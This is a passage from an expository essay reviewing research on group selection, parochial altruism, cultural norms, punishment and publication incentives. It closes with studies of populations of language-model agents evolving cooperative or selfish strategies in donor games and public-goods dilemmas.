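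*Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations* (2015) varies the simulation by changing how agents reproduce. Instead of cloning themselves, agents have children with a partner, who can come from another group if the two cooperate. Humanitarians then beat ethnocentrics, provided that the helper gives up little compared with what the recipient gains. An ethnocentric living near a border has few potential partners because it won't cooperate with the agents on the other side, whereas a humanitarian can choose from both sides. Humanitarian couples with different tags also have humanitarian children with different tags, which creates more borders where ethnocentrics are at a disadvantage. Ethnocentrism won again when mating between groups was prohibited or agents went back to cloning. The outcome depends on whether agents need something from outsiders that they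 can get only by cooperating.

### Rewards that cross group boundaries

In the models so far, an agent can help its own group or everyone it meets, but no project benefits the whole population. *The evolution of universal cooperation* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2023) adds one. Eight agents are split into two groups of four, and each agent has one unit. It can keep the unit, put it into its group's club good, which doubles it and divides it among the group's four members, or put it into a public good, which triples it and divides it among all eight agents. An agent always does best by keeping its unit, but the population does best when everyone contributes to the public good.

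Each agent then meets a partner and can give up 1 unit to provide that partner with a larger benefit. Universal cooperators contribute to the public good and help partners who also contribute to it. Parochial cooperators contribute to the club good and help only the parochial cooperators in their own group. Free riders do neither. After each round, one agent may copy another's strategy, and more successful strategies are more likely to be copied. The agent can copy anyone in either group, and no group replaces another, so any parochialism that appears does not come from selection on whole groups.

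Frequent contact between groups reduces the gain from parochial cooperation but not from universal cooperation. Suppose the recipient of help gains 3 and the helper loses 1. If everyone is a parochial cooperator and agents only meet members of their own group, each gains 3 − 1 = 2 per round. If half the meetings are with the other group, that falls to 1, because parochial cooperators don't help outsiders. If everyone is a universal cooperator, each gains 2 in both cases.

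Without such contact, universal cooperators are easy to exploit. If one group contributes everything to the public good and the other contributes everything to its own club good, each member of the universal group earns 1.5 from the two goods and each member of the parochial group earns 3.5. Contact alone does not produce universal cooperation, though. When the benefit from help is only 2.5, free riders take over if boundaries are open, while closed groups keep their parochial cooperation. When Gross and colleagues raised the benefit to 7, closed boundaries still produced parochial cooperation, but open ones produced universal cooperation.

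Larger simulations showed that universal cooperation becomes 1.2% rarer with each additional group a population is split into, and more common as the groups get larger. Traulsen and Nowak found that cooperation evolves most easily in many small groups. Small groups may therefore make cooperation easier to start but harder to extend beyond the group. A developer running hundreds of small teams that never deal with one another would get both effects.

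Gross and colleagues also tested the game on 336 people, with a benefit of 3 for help and 20 rounds of play. When participants could reward only members of their own group, they chose the public good with a probability of 52% and the club good with a probability of 37%. When they met members of both groups equally often, the probability rose to 73% for the public good and fell to 20% for the club good. This shift matched the prediction. But with closed boundaries the simulations had led to parochial cooperation, while people still chose the public good about half the time. Participants with more prosocial preferences cooperated across the boundary more often in both versions, so people's choices evidently also reflected habits they had before the experiment, not just its incentives.

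Researchers dispute how often real groups meet the model's conditions. In *Reply to Gross et al*, Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) agree that global cooperation would be more stable if people dealt with many outsiders more often than with insiders, but object that local groups are by definition the people we deal with more often. This objection limits how far the result extends to villages or nations, but it matters less for software, since a developer can choose how often agents from different teams interact.

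### What people do to outsiders

Choi and Bowles compared their model with an experiment in Papua New Guinea that Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr published in 2006. Participants gave more to people from their own language group than to others. They could also pay to punish ungenerous people, and they punished offences against their own group more severely when the offender came from the other language group. Punishment cost the target three times what it cost the punisher, so punishing an outsider left the punisher's group relatively better off. Choi and Bowles point out that parochial altruists would behave this way. But every punished outsider had first treated someone badly, so the results could reflect either an urge to harm outsiders or an urge to defend insiders.

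The evidence that people favour insiders is much stronger. A 2014 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu found that people cooperate somewhat more with members of their own group than with outsiders, and attributed the difference to favouritism towards insiders rather than hostility to outsiders. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* found a similar degree of favouritism in every country studied. Societies seem to differ more in how readily their members cooperate with strangers in general.

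Favouring insiders can hurt outsiders whether or not the insiders dislike them. In *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, Houf and Schwieren (2026) had 376 people at two German universities roll a die 60 times and distribute tokens among groups according to the result. They rolled in private, so nobody could check whether they followed the rule. Participants cheated in favour of their own group, and because the number of tokens was fixed, the out-group got fewer.

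Some participants also faced a third group that partly resembled their own. They treated it as another out-group if it shared only one marker with them. If it shared two, one of which was their university, they treated it neither better nor worse than the rule required, but only in the second half of the experiment, after they had reread the instructions. The boundary of the in-group is therefore less sharp than in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation, where an agent either has the right tag or doesn't.

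To separate favouring one's own group from harming another, experimenters need a game in which people can help their group without hurting anyone. Columbus and colleagues used one with two groups of three players. Players can keep their money or give it up to help their group, and each unit given brings every member 0.5, including the giver. They can also give in a way that helps their group equally but takes 0.5 per unit from each member of the other group. Both options cost the player 1 per unit and bring the group 1.5. A score based only on the group's earnings would be the same for both, and under the model of selection in the first section, chance would decide between them.

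In earlier experiments with this game, most players helped their own group without harming the other when they had that option, even when the groups had a history of conflict. Columbus and colleagues list several other studies in which people who cooperated more with insiders also cooperated more with outsiders. In their own experiment, 973 supporters of the Democratic Party played against Republicans, and those who valued their own group more were no more likely to harm the other group.

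In *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups* (Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues, 2018), participants became less willing to help their own group when doing so hurt outsiders, so they gave weight to outsiders' losses even though those losses did not count against them.

These results are evidence against the idea that people have an appetite for harming outsiders, but they damage the simulation less than they seem to. In its warlike state, about 85% of agents are altruists and about 85% are parochial. If the two traits were unrelated, about 72% of agents would have both, and the reported figure is two thirds. As far as one can tell from such rounded numbers, the simulation predicts that both traits will be common, but not that the most altruistic individuals will be the most hostile. Choi and Bowles's simulation is harder to reconcile with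 the fact that most people turn down a free opportunity to do harm.

### Harm in anticipation of harm

The main objection to this evidence is that outsiders in laboratory experiments are usually harmless, and people treat a threatening group differently. Columbus and colleagues tested this by varying whether the Republicans' choices could hurt the Democrats. Players who expected an attack struck first, but only when the other side could carry it out. The researchers call this parochial reciprocity, meaning retaliation against actual or expected harm to one's group.

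Conditional aggression fits what is known about raiding societies better than constant aggression does. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, people were reluctant to live with the fiercest warriors because of the danger of return raids. An unprovoked attack makes enemies for the whole group, so the group has reason to discourage it. Once the group is threatened, it may reward members for attacking.

The reply shows that groups can end up fighting without an innate hatred of outsiders, though it does not support the view that people have one. If each side expects an attack, each has a reason to strike first, and a first strike confirms what the other side expected. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* describes such spirals of violence and hatred as psychological war traps, which can begin with a few extreme individuals and then shape the attitudes of entire populations.

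*Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict* (Böhm, 2016) distinguishes weak parochial altruism, in which people help only their own group, from strong parochial altruism, in which they also harm outsiders. The experiments support the weak form well, but they support the strong form mostly where outsiders pose a threat or where one group can gain only if another loses.

Choi and Bowles say they have not shown that people have genes for warfare, only that such genes, if they existed, could have evolved together with altruism. Their agents inherit altruism and hostility to outsiders from their parents and cannot learn, while real people pick up much of their attitude to strangers from peers and teachers. Choi and Bowles note that teaching can redirect or override human parochialism.

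## Human norms that spread because groups with them did better

Attitudes to strangers are one product of cultural evolution, the change in a population's behaviour as people imitate and teach one another and some learned practices outlast others. Cultural group selection is the part of this change that happens because groups with some norms (shared rules of behaviour) do better than groups with others.

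Supporters of cultural group selection want to explain cooperation on a larger scale than selection on genes seems able to produce. Richerson and colleagues (2016), in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, point out that in models like Choi and Bowles's, genetic group selection can sustain warfare only in groups of up to a few dozen people. The Battle of Stalingrad involved more than 1.7 million soldiers, most of them strangers to one another. Norms can hold such large groups together, but a norm that helps a group win may not be prosocial, meaning that it benefits the people it affects, including those outside the group.

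### How groups stay different

Selection between groups requires groups to differ, but migration tends to make them more alike because people bring their customs with them. Conformity can preserve these differences. Suppose a fifth of the adults in a village are newcomers with a different custom. If every child copies one adult at random, a fifth of the next generation will have the new custom. If every child instead looks at three adults at random and does what most of them do, the share falls to 10%, and to 3% in the following generation.

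Punishment has a similar effect, because groups punish newcomers who keep their old customs. Dialect and dress also help by showing children whom to copy. Institutions such as courts are hard to borrow because an outsider seldom sees all the rules working together, and nobody can try out a court alone.

Richerson and colleagues measure these differences by the fraction of a trait's total variance that lies between groups, which served as relatedness, $r$, in the first section's worked example. By the rule given there, costly help spreads only if the benefit to the group exceeds the cost divided by this fraction. The benefit must be more than 100 times the cost if the fraction is 0.01, but only more than ten times if it is 0.1. Bell, Richerson and McElreath had earlier found that cultural differences between neighbouring groups were roughly ten times as large as genetic ones, so the condition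 is much easier for cultural traits to meet.

The cultural figures come from opinion surveys. They range from 0.008, for Democrats' and Republicans' views in Georgia on American spending against AIDS in Africa, to 0.612, for views in Saudi Arabia and Lebanon on the clergy's role in politics. Ruth Mace and Antonio Silva object, in a commentary published with the article, that such opinions are not cooperative behaviour. Robert Ross and Quentin Atkinson add that customs may change gradually with distance, so that two distant samples look like separate groups even if no boundary lies between them. When they compared 700 versions of a folktale from 31 European groups, geographic distance explained 6.6% of the variation between versions and group boundaries explained 3.7%.

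### Conquest, imitation and migration

If groups differ, a successful group's norms can spread by conquest, when the winners replace or absorb the losers. The Comanche, for example, turned captives and their descendants into Comanche within a generation or two. Norms can also spread by imitation. German dye firms built the first industrial research laboratories and dominated the world market by 1900, and Britain and the United States later copied German research institutions on a large scale. Finally, norms can spread by migration. In one experiment, people readily left groups that could not punish members and joined groups that could.

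These routes affect other groups differently. Conquest rewards a group for harming its rivals, as in Choi and Bowles's simulation. Imitation requires no harm to anyone. A group loses nothing, for example, when others copy its way of running a court. But people can copy a practice that makes money at customers' expense just as readily as one that makes money honestly.

In another of the commentaries, Olivier Morin doubts that imitation and migration are forms of group selection. People normally join groups that offer them a better life and copy practices that benefit them, so individual interest is enough to explain both, and neither leads people to sacrifice themselves for the group. He calls group selection without competing coalitions "Hamlet without the prince". The objection is fair if the theory is supposed to explain altruism, but it matters less for collusion, because members of a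 group can hurt outsiders without giving up anything themselves.

### How long a norm takes to spread in New Guinea

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used ethnographic records from New Guinea, where small groups often fought, to estimate how fast conflict between groups could spread a norm. According to Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, the median extinction rate was 16.7% of groups per 25-year generation, with a range of 1.6% to 31.3%. Among the Mae Enga, one of the best-documented peoples, the rate was 18%. The anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt estimated that 35% of Mae Enga men died from war.

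A clan usually went extinct when it lost a war to a neighbour and most of its members scattered to other clans, where they had relatives. Their genes survived, but their clan's customs could disappear if they adopted those of their hosts. A war can therefore select strongly on norms while selecting only weakly on genes.

Soltis and colleagues concluded that a norm that benefits groups would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of them. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose groups with the norm never go extinct, 16.7% of the others do each generation, and the survivors fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.833, or 1.2, per generation. Going from 10% of groups to 90% multiplies that ratio by 81, which takes 24 generations, or about 600 years. If the norm only halves the risk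 of extinction, the spread takes about 1,150 years. At the lowest extinction rate in the data, even a norm that fully prevents extinction would take almost 7,000 years.

These are estimates of what could happen. Soltis and colleagues had data on how often groups disappeared, but they did not follow a particular norm as it spread from winners to losers. If clans lost wars because they were small or unlucky, their disappearance did not select for any norm.

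Another problem, according to Turchin, is that the groups in the data are mostly clans. Several clans make up a tribe, and several tribes make up a people with its own language. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole peoples rarely replaced one another. Most wars were between clans that spoke the same language and presumably shared many norms. When one such clan replaces another, the shared norms stay as common as before. Turchin concludes that frequent war between clans did little to produce larger societies. The estimate of 500 to 1,000 years is best read as applying to customs that vary from clan to clan.

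### How punishment can stabilise any norm

*Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) models groups whose members decide whether to cooperate and can then punish particular individuals at some loss to themselves. The "moralistic" strategy is to cooperate, to punish anyone who doesn't, and to punish anyone who fails to punish. If punishment is severe enough, this strategy is stable once it is common, meaning that nobody gains by abandoning it. But the same is true if the strategy requires some other act that leaves the person doing it worse off, even one that benefits no one.

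A small example shows why. In a group of eleven members, following the norm lowers a member's payoff by 1. If someone breaks the norm, each of the other ten loses 0.1 by punishing the offender, who loses 0.5 per punisher, or 5 in all. The group could have one of three norms. The first requires an act that gives every other member 0.3, the second an act that takes 0.3 from every other member, and the third an act that gives every other member 0.3 but takes 4 from a customer. The table shows one member's payoff under each norm when the other ten all follow it.

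| What the norm requires | Follows the norm | Breaks it, no punishment | Breaks it, others punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping the group | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Harming the group | −4 | −3 | −8 |
| Helping the group at a customer's expense | 2 | 3 | −2 |

A member who breaks any of the norms gains 1 if there is no punishment and loses 4 if there is. The norm's benefits or harms don't affect these amounts, because he receives them from the other ten whether he complies or not. The members of the group with the harmful norm would all be better off without it, but a member who stops following it alone is worse off.

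Real norms can work like this. In their commentary on the 2016 article, Joseph Henrich and Boyd note that a person's reputation can depend on leading an attack on the next valley or on practices such as female infibulation. Richerson and colleagues cite an experiment by Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter in 16 societies, in which participants contributed money to a common pot and could pay to punish one another. Cooperation was high where participants punished those who gave little, but low in societies where they also punished those who gave a lot.

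The example doesn't explain why anyone punishes. Henrich and Boyd (2001) observe that punishers provide a public good, since everyone benefits when they make others follow the norm. A member who follows the norm but leaves the punishing to others saves 0.1 for each offence. Punishing such members would solve this problem, but members could leave that punishing to others too.

Henrich and Boyd's solution is conformity, the tendency to copy the majority. A punisher loses something only when someone breaks the norm. A person who punishes others for failing to punish loses something only when someone breaks the norm and someone else then fails to punish, which is rarer. The expected loss shrinks with each further level of punishment, until even a slight tendency to conform outweighs it. People at that level keep punishing, which keeps everyone at the lower levels punishing and following the norm.

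Punishment also has to start with enough punishers to deter an offender. In the example, an offender facing a lone punisher would lose 0.5, which is less than the 1 lost by complying, so the offender would carry on. With three punishers, the offender would lose 1.5 and would do better to comply. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which punishment works collectively like this, provided that enough members take part.

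Competition between groups could remove the norm that harms its own group. Members of a group with that norm get −4 each, while members of a group with the helpful norm get 2, so the second group should grow faster, win more wars and attract more imitators. But members of the group that exploits the customer also get 2 each, so competition does not remove that group's norm, and punishment can deter members from ending the exploitation or warning the customer.

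### Whether competition widened cooperation

Henrich, Richerson and their colleagues argue that competition between groups favoured norms that got more and more people to cooperate. Some of their best evidence comes from the Turkana, about a million herders in northern Kenya who raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. A raiding party averages 315 men, who come from many parts of Turkana territory and are mostly not close relatives. Peers punish cowardice. Violence between Turkana accounts for 1% of deaths among Turkana men, and raids between peoples account for 50%.

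When researchers described imaginary raids to Turkana men, the men strongly approved of raiders who took animals from another people but strongly disapproved of those who raided another Turkana territory, although the men's own territory would have gained either way. Norms have thus extended peace from neighbours to a million Turkana, but not to other peoples. This pattern resembles the parochial altruism in Choi and Bowles's simulation, except that the Turkana learn whom to help and whom to raid.

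Pat Barclay and Daniel Krupp argue in another commentary that a trait can be common in successful groups without having caused their success. To demonstrate cultural group selection, researchers would have to show that a norm caused groups to win and that people learned it. Max Krasnow and Andrew Delton complain that the theory has produced no new, confirmed predictions in 30 years, and that pointing out that people have language, religion and punishment explains little.

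Dorsa Amir, Matthew Jordan and David Rand accept that norms evolve but think selection on individuals can explain them. They give the example of a group that votes on how much each member must pay into a common fund. If everyone has to pay the amount favoured by the median voter, nobody can free-ride, so even a selfish member will vote for a contribution. People adopt the institution because it benefits them individually, though it also benefits the group.

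Shakti Lamba tested whether people copy each other's cooperation. In 14 villages of the Pahari Korwa, a people in India, participants played a game in which they could contribute real money to a group pot. Lamba found little sign that they copied either the majority or the highest earners, and they were less likely to copy more generous behaviour. Cooperation also varied considerably between villages, partly because of the villages' size and their inhabitants' ages. If cooperation varies this much among people who share a culture, some of the variation between cultures may not be due to norms.

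Silva and Mace's field experiments in Northern Ireland also fit the theory poorly. People with more exposure to conflict cooperated less with the other community, as expected, but they did not cooperate more with their own.

Henrich and Boyd reply that critics often set up a false choice between individual motives and group selection. Reciprocity and concern for reputation may well drive individual behaviour, but norms determine what earns a good reputation, and groups with useful norms may outcompete others. This answers the claim that individual motives leave no room for group selection, but not Barclay and Krupp's demand for evidence that particular norms spread in this way. Richerson and colleagues admit that no large body of studies has accurately measured the strength of any of the three routes. There is good evidence that norms differ between groups and that groups compete, but the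 claim that this competition explains most large-scale cooperation is still mostly an inference.

### When norms extend to strangers

Richerson and colleagues write that cultural group selection "is not utopian!" They do not expect group competition to make people kind to everyone. Religions that create solidarity among believers sometimes also create fear and hatred of others. But they also describe several conditions under which norms came to cover more people.

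One such norm is a moral system shared across tribes or cultures. The universal religions that arose around 500 BCE had rituals and ethical rules that could unite people from different cultures, which helped empires grow large enough to resist invaders from Central Asia. Early Islam reduced fighting between small tribes and supported long-distance trade. In both cases the in-group grew, partly because a larger group was better at dealing with enemies, and people outside it did not necessarily benefit.

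Another condition is enforcement that does not depend on knowing people personally. Merchants in medieval Genoa at first relied on one another's reputations. As trade grew, checking reputations took too much of their time, and they turned to formal law, which can protect a stranger whom no merchant has a personal reason to treat well.

Trade itself may also encourage fairness. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 populations divide money with anonymous partners. Offers were fairer where people bought more of their food and where they belonged to a world religion. This is a correlation, and fair-minded people may also find it easier to build markets. But the link with markets fits the simulation in the previous section, in which humanitarians beat ethnocentrics once agents needed something from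 outsiders.

Contact between groups can also undermine norms that benefit the group. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 people who copy one another's practices for using AI. One practice gives the user better results immediately, while the other preserves the variety a group needs to keep improving. In a simulation with three groups, the variety-preserving practice took over when people had 85% of their encounters within their own group. With other settings, the share had to be above about 90% for this to happen. When anyone could meet anyone, the practice with immediate benefits took over. If people copy across groups too quickly, that practice spreads into a group that preserves variety before the group's long-term advantage can appear.

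This complicates the earlier finding by Gross and colleagues that frequent contact between groups can support universal cooperation. Their agents used contact to reward outsiders who contributed to the common good, while Zhong and colleagues' agents used it only to copy whoever was more skilled. Whether open boundaries help seems to depend on how agents use the contact.

Governments can also make competition benefit outsiders by limiting how groups may win. Richerson and colleagues describe competition between firms as cultural group selection, since well-run firms survive and others copy them. A firm can profit by improving its product or by agreeing with its rivals to keep prices high. Laws against collusion make the second method risky, giving firms more reason to compete in ways that benefit customers. These laws in effect penalize firms for their customers' losses, but only when an authority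 discovers the agreement.

### Laboratories selected on their publications

Research groups also compete under a score set by others. Journals decide what to publish, and universities use publication records to decide whom to hire. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled what happens to research methods when laboratories copy those that publish most.

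The model has 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which only 10% are true. A laboratory's power, $W$, is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Its effort, $e$, is the care it takes to avoid detecting effects that don't. The chance that it wrongly confirms a false hypothesis is

$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1-W)e}$$

At the start, power is 0.8 and effort is 75, so a laboratory's chance of a false positive is 5%. More effort makes a laboratory more accurate but slower. Laboratories earn credit for publishing new positive results and nothing for new negative ones. At each step, an old laboratory closes, and the laboratory with the most credit in a random sample produces a successor that inherits its methods with occasional small changes.

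The starting values show that selection will favour careless laboratories. A careful laboratory that tests 100 hypotheses confirms 8 of the 10 true ones and 4.5 of the 90 false ones, so 36% of its published findings are wrong. A laboratory with the minimum effort of 1 also confirms 8 true hypotheses, but it confirms 60 false ones, so 88% of its findings are wrong. Because the careless laboratory confirms more hypotheses and also works faster, testing 100 in the time the careful one tests about 62, it publishes almost nine times as many papers.

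When Smaldino and McElreath held statistical power constant and let effort evolve, effort fell and the share of false findings rose sharply. Each laboratory in the model uses the methods it inherited, and methods that produce more papers are passed on to more new laboratories. No laboratory cheats or chooses its methods strategically. Journals and hiring committees, the overseers in this case, select for publications and end up with a literature that misleads them.

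The model shows that a group can come to defeat its overseers' purpose without anyone intending to. This is not quite collusion, because the model treats each laboratory as a single unit and does not include colleagues who help one another. In a real laboratory, members who share credit for each paper would also have a reason not to question one another's results.

Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed six decades of studies of statistical power in the behavioural sciences. Average power to detect small effects was about 24% and had not improved despite repeated calls for larger samples. This finding supports their view that advice achieves little while the rewards stay the same. The review does not directly test the simulation, in which effort fell while power stayed at 80%.

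In the model, having laboratories check one another's findings slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications. A laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it got for a new publication. But some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck, and because they published so much, they earned the most credit and had the most successors.

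## Populations of language-model agents that copy the most successful

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careless methods spread because new laboratories inherited them from productive old ones. Language-model agents can inherit habits even more easily, because a strategy written in plain words can be copied into a new agent's prompt, the text that tells a model what to do. A population can therefore evolve without anyone retraining the model. Since 2024, researchers have tested several such populations in social dilemmas. In nearly all of them, agents survived or were copied based on their own scores rather than their group's.

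### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents pair off at random, one of each pair decides how much to give away, and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so only later partners can reward a donor's generosity. They can do so because every donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. Agents would finish with 30,720 units on average if everyone always gave everything, and with 10 if nobody gave anything.

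The six agents with the most resources survive, and six newcomers replace the others. Each newcomer reads the survivors' strategies and scores, then writes a modified strategy. This continues for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

Only the Claude populations grew richer on average over the generations. All five GPT-4o populations grew slightly poorer, and several Gemini populations improved for a while and then crashed. One first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to open with a gift of 20%, and one in the tenth generation planned to open with 6%. A first-generation Claude agent planned to open with 40%, and one in the tenth generation with 62%. But two of the five Claude runs failed. Their first generations gave away 44% and 47% of their resources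 on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs some minimum of initial generosity for cooperation to develop, though five runs are too few to establish this.

In a second version of the game, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude populations tended to do better with this option, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65%, which made little difference. The threat of punishment alone may have helped the Claude populations, but their results varied so much between runs that the improvement could also be due to chance.

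Survival depended on each agent's own resources. Each population was a single group that did not compete with others, so there was no selection for populations that did well as a whole. The survival rule penalised generosity, because a donor who gave up one unit gave two to a competitor for the same six places. Generous agents could survive only if others rewarded them enough. In the best Claude run, selection favoured the more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run.

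The rest of the increase may have come from how newcomers wrote their strategies rather than from which agents survived. Claude newcomers often wrote strategies more generous than those they had read, while GPT-4o newcomers often wrote stingier ones. In the Price equation, this change belongs to the transmission term, not the selection term. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and do not rule it out. If it is correct, much of the difference between the populations comes from tendencies each model had before the game began.

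### Three games and 512 users

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a much larger population with newer models. It used three games of 20 rounds each. In every round, a player either cooperates or doesn't, knowing only how many others cooperated in the previous round. The table gives the payoffs per round in a group of $n$ players, of whom $n_c$ cooperate.

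| Game | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | $2n_c/n$ | $2n_c/n + 1$ |
| Collective risk dilemma | 2 if at least half cooperate, otherwise 0 | 3 if at least half cooperate, otherwise 1 |
| Common pool resource | $S/2n$ | $S/n$ |

In the public goods game, each player gets 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. In the collective risk dilemma, the group avoids a disaster if half its members contribute, and further contributions are wasted. In the third game, players harvest from a shared stock $S$, such as a forest, and cooperating means taking half as much. If everyone cooperates, half the stock remains and grows back in full, but if everyone takes the larger amount, nothing is left to grow. The growth rule implies that the stock will eventually run out unless more than two thirds of the group cooperate.

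Willis and colleagues asked the models for complete strategies rather than round-by-round moves. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) had used the same method for the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma. Each prompt used words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial" to ask for a Collective strategy, or words such as "opportunistic" to ask for a Selfish one. The model first described the strategy in words and then translated it into computer code. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 Collective and 512 Selfish strategies for each game, 9,216 in total.

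Most of these strategies respond to what others do. In the public goods game, a typical Collective strategy by Claude contributes in the first round and keeps contributing as long as at least half of the other players do. If fewer do, it contributes less and less often. A typical Selfish strategy by GPT contributes only after at least half of the others have contributed for two rounds in a row, and never in the last round.

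In the evolutionary part of the study, 512 simulated users each have an assistant with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. They play in random groups of 4, or in a separate experiment of 64, until everyone has played at least four games. Each user $i$ then looks at one randomly chosen user $j$ and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_j - \pi_i)}}$$

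Here $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the two users' total payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of selection and is 1 in the main experiment. At that value, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and one who scored 0.1 higher about 52.5% of the time. The largest possible gap raises the probability to only 73%. This preference for success is mild, but it operates for 2,000 generations. Occasional random changes of model or attitude keep all six combinations in the population.

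The results are averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from 0% (the lowest possible total) to 100% (the highest).

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Users with Collective strategies, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Users with Collective strategies, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

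Large groups did badly in all three games. The 23% for collective risk is a poor result, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes scores 24%. Such a group scores above zero because the lowest total in that game comes from having one contributor too few.

### Why small groups did better

Willis and colleagues write that the result for small groups is "likely due to group selection". If half the users have Collective strategies, one in 16 random groups of 4 will be all Collective. These groups do well, and other users copy their members, even if Collective users do worse than Selfish ones in every group that has both. In groups of 64, an all-Collective group almost never forms, and every group has nearly the same mix. When groups form at random, a fraction $1/n$ of the variance in strategy is between groups, which is 25% for groups of 4 and 1.6% for groups of 64.

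Willis and colleagues did not isolate this effect, and it can't be the whole explanation. A contribution in the public goods game costs 1 and brings the group 2. In groups of 4, relatedness is 0.25, so Hamilton's rule gives 0.25 × 2 − 1 = −0.5. In groups of 64, the result is −0.97. Users who always contributed would therefore become less common in both, though more slowly in groups of 4.

Reciprocity could make up the difference. In a group of 4, each member sees only three others, so one contribution can be enough to keep a conditional cooperator contributing. In a group of 64, each member sees 63 others, and a single contribution rarely changes another member's decision. A contributor in a small group may therefore get back more than its share of its own contribution, because it also gets a share of the contributions it prompts.

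Another result counts against selection between groups as the main cause. Willis and colleagues expected such selection to depend on chance, because some users happen to land in cooperative groups, and averaging over many games removes that luck. But when they raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, the results barely changed. The share of Collective users in groups of 4 was 40%, 19% and 54% with 16 games, compared with 40%, 18% and 56% with 4.

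If users copied one another without regard to success, Collective and Selfish users would each make up 50% of the population on average. In groups of 4, Collective users, who had asked for a cooperative assistant, ended above 50% only in the common pool game. With selection four times as strong, their share in that game fell to 12%, yet welfare rose to 94%. Gemini's Selfish strategies, which harvest with restraint in small groups, had taken over 87% of the population.

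Evolution does not account for all of the difference between small and large groups. When Willis and colleagues had 64 of Gemini's Collective strategies play the common pool game together without selection, welfare reached only 50%.

Cooperation also does well when agents play in pairs. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. Populations of 12 agents then evolved until only one of the three attitudes was left. When the attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperation won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies won most often in the other two. Aggression won most of the time, in up to 77% of runs, when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and moves sometimes flipped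 at random.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes the apparent conflict with Willis and colleagues' results and leaves open whether the imitation rule or the population size explains it. The number of agents that play together in each group is at least as plausible an explanation. GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most cooperative populations in the two-player game, but its Selfish strategies made up 65% of the population in the public goods game with groups of 64, and 80% in the collective risk dilemma. In the two-player game, a player can respond directly to an aggressive partner. GPT's aggressive strategies earned about 1 point per round in that game, while cooperative pairs earned 3.

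*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes 50 GPT-4o agents whose prompts evolved over 100 generations. The paper reports that cooperation lasted throughout, but that its stability depended heavily on the network connecting the agents.

### One table or several

The number of groups can matter as much as their size, as it does in Traulsen and Nowak's condition. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) kept groups at six players and varied the population size. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. The group's target is 120 units, a fair share of 20 per player. If contributions fall short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability.

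Within a group, whoever contributes less keeps more, whether or not the group succeeds. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed exactly 2 units per round. Qwen3-235B usually did the same for nine rounds and then contributed nothing in the last. If one such Qwen agent joins five Gemini agents, the group collects 118 units and misses the target. With a 90% risk of catastrophe, the Qwen agent can expect to keep 2.2 units and each Gemini agent 2.0. Six Gemini agents would have kept 20 each. The Qwen agent therefore does better than the rest of its group but far worse than if it had contributed 2 units in the last round.

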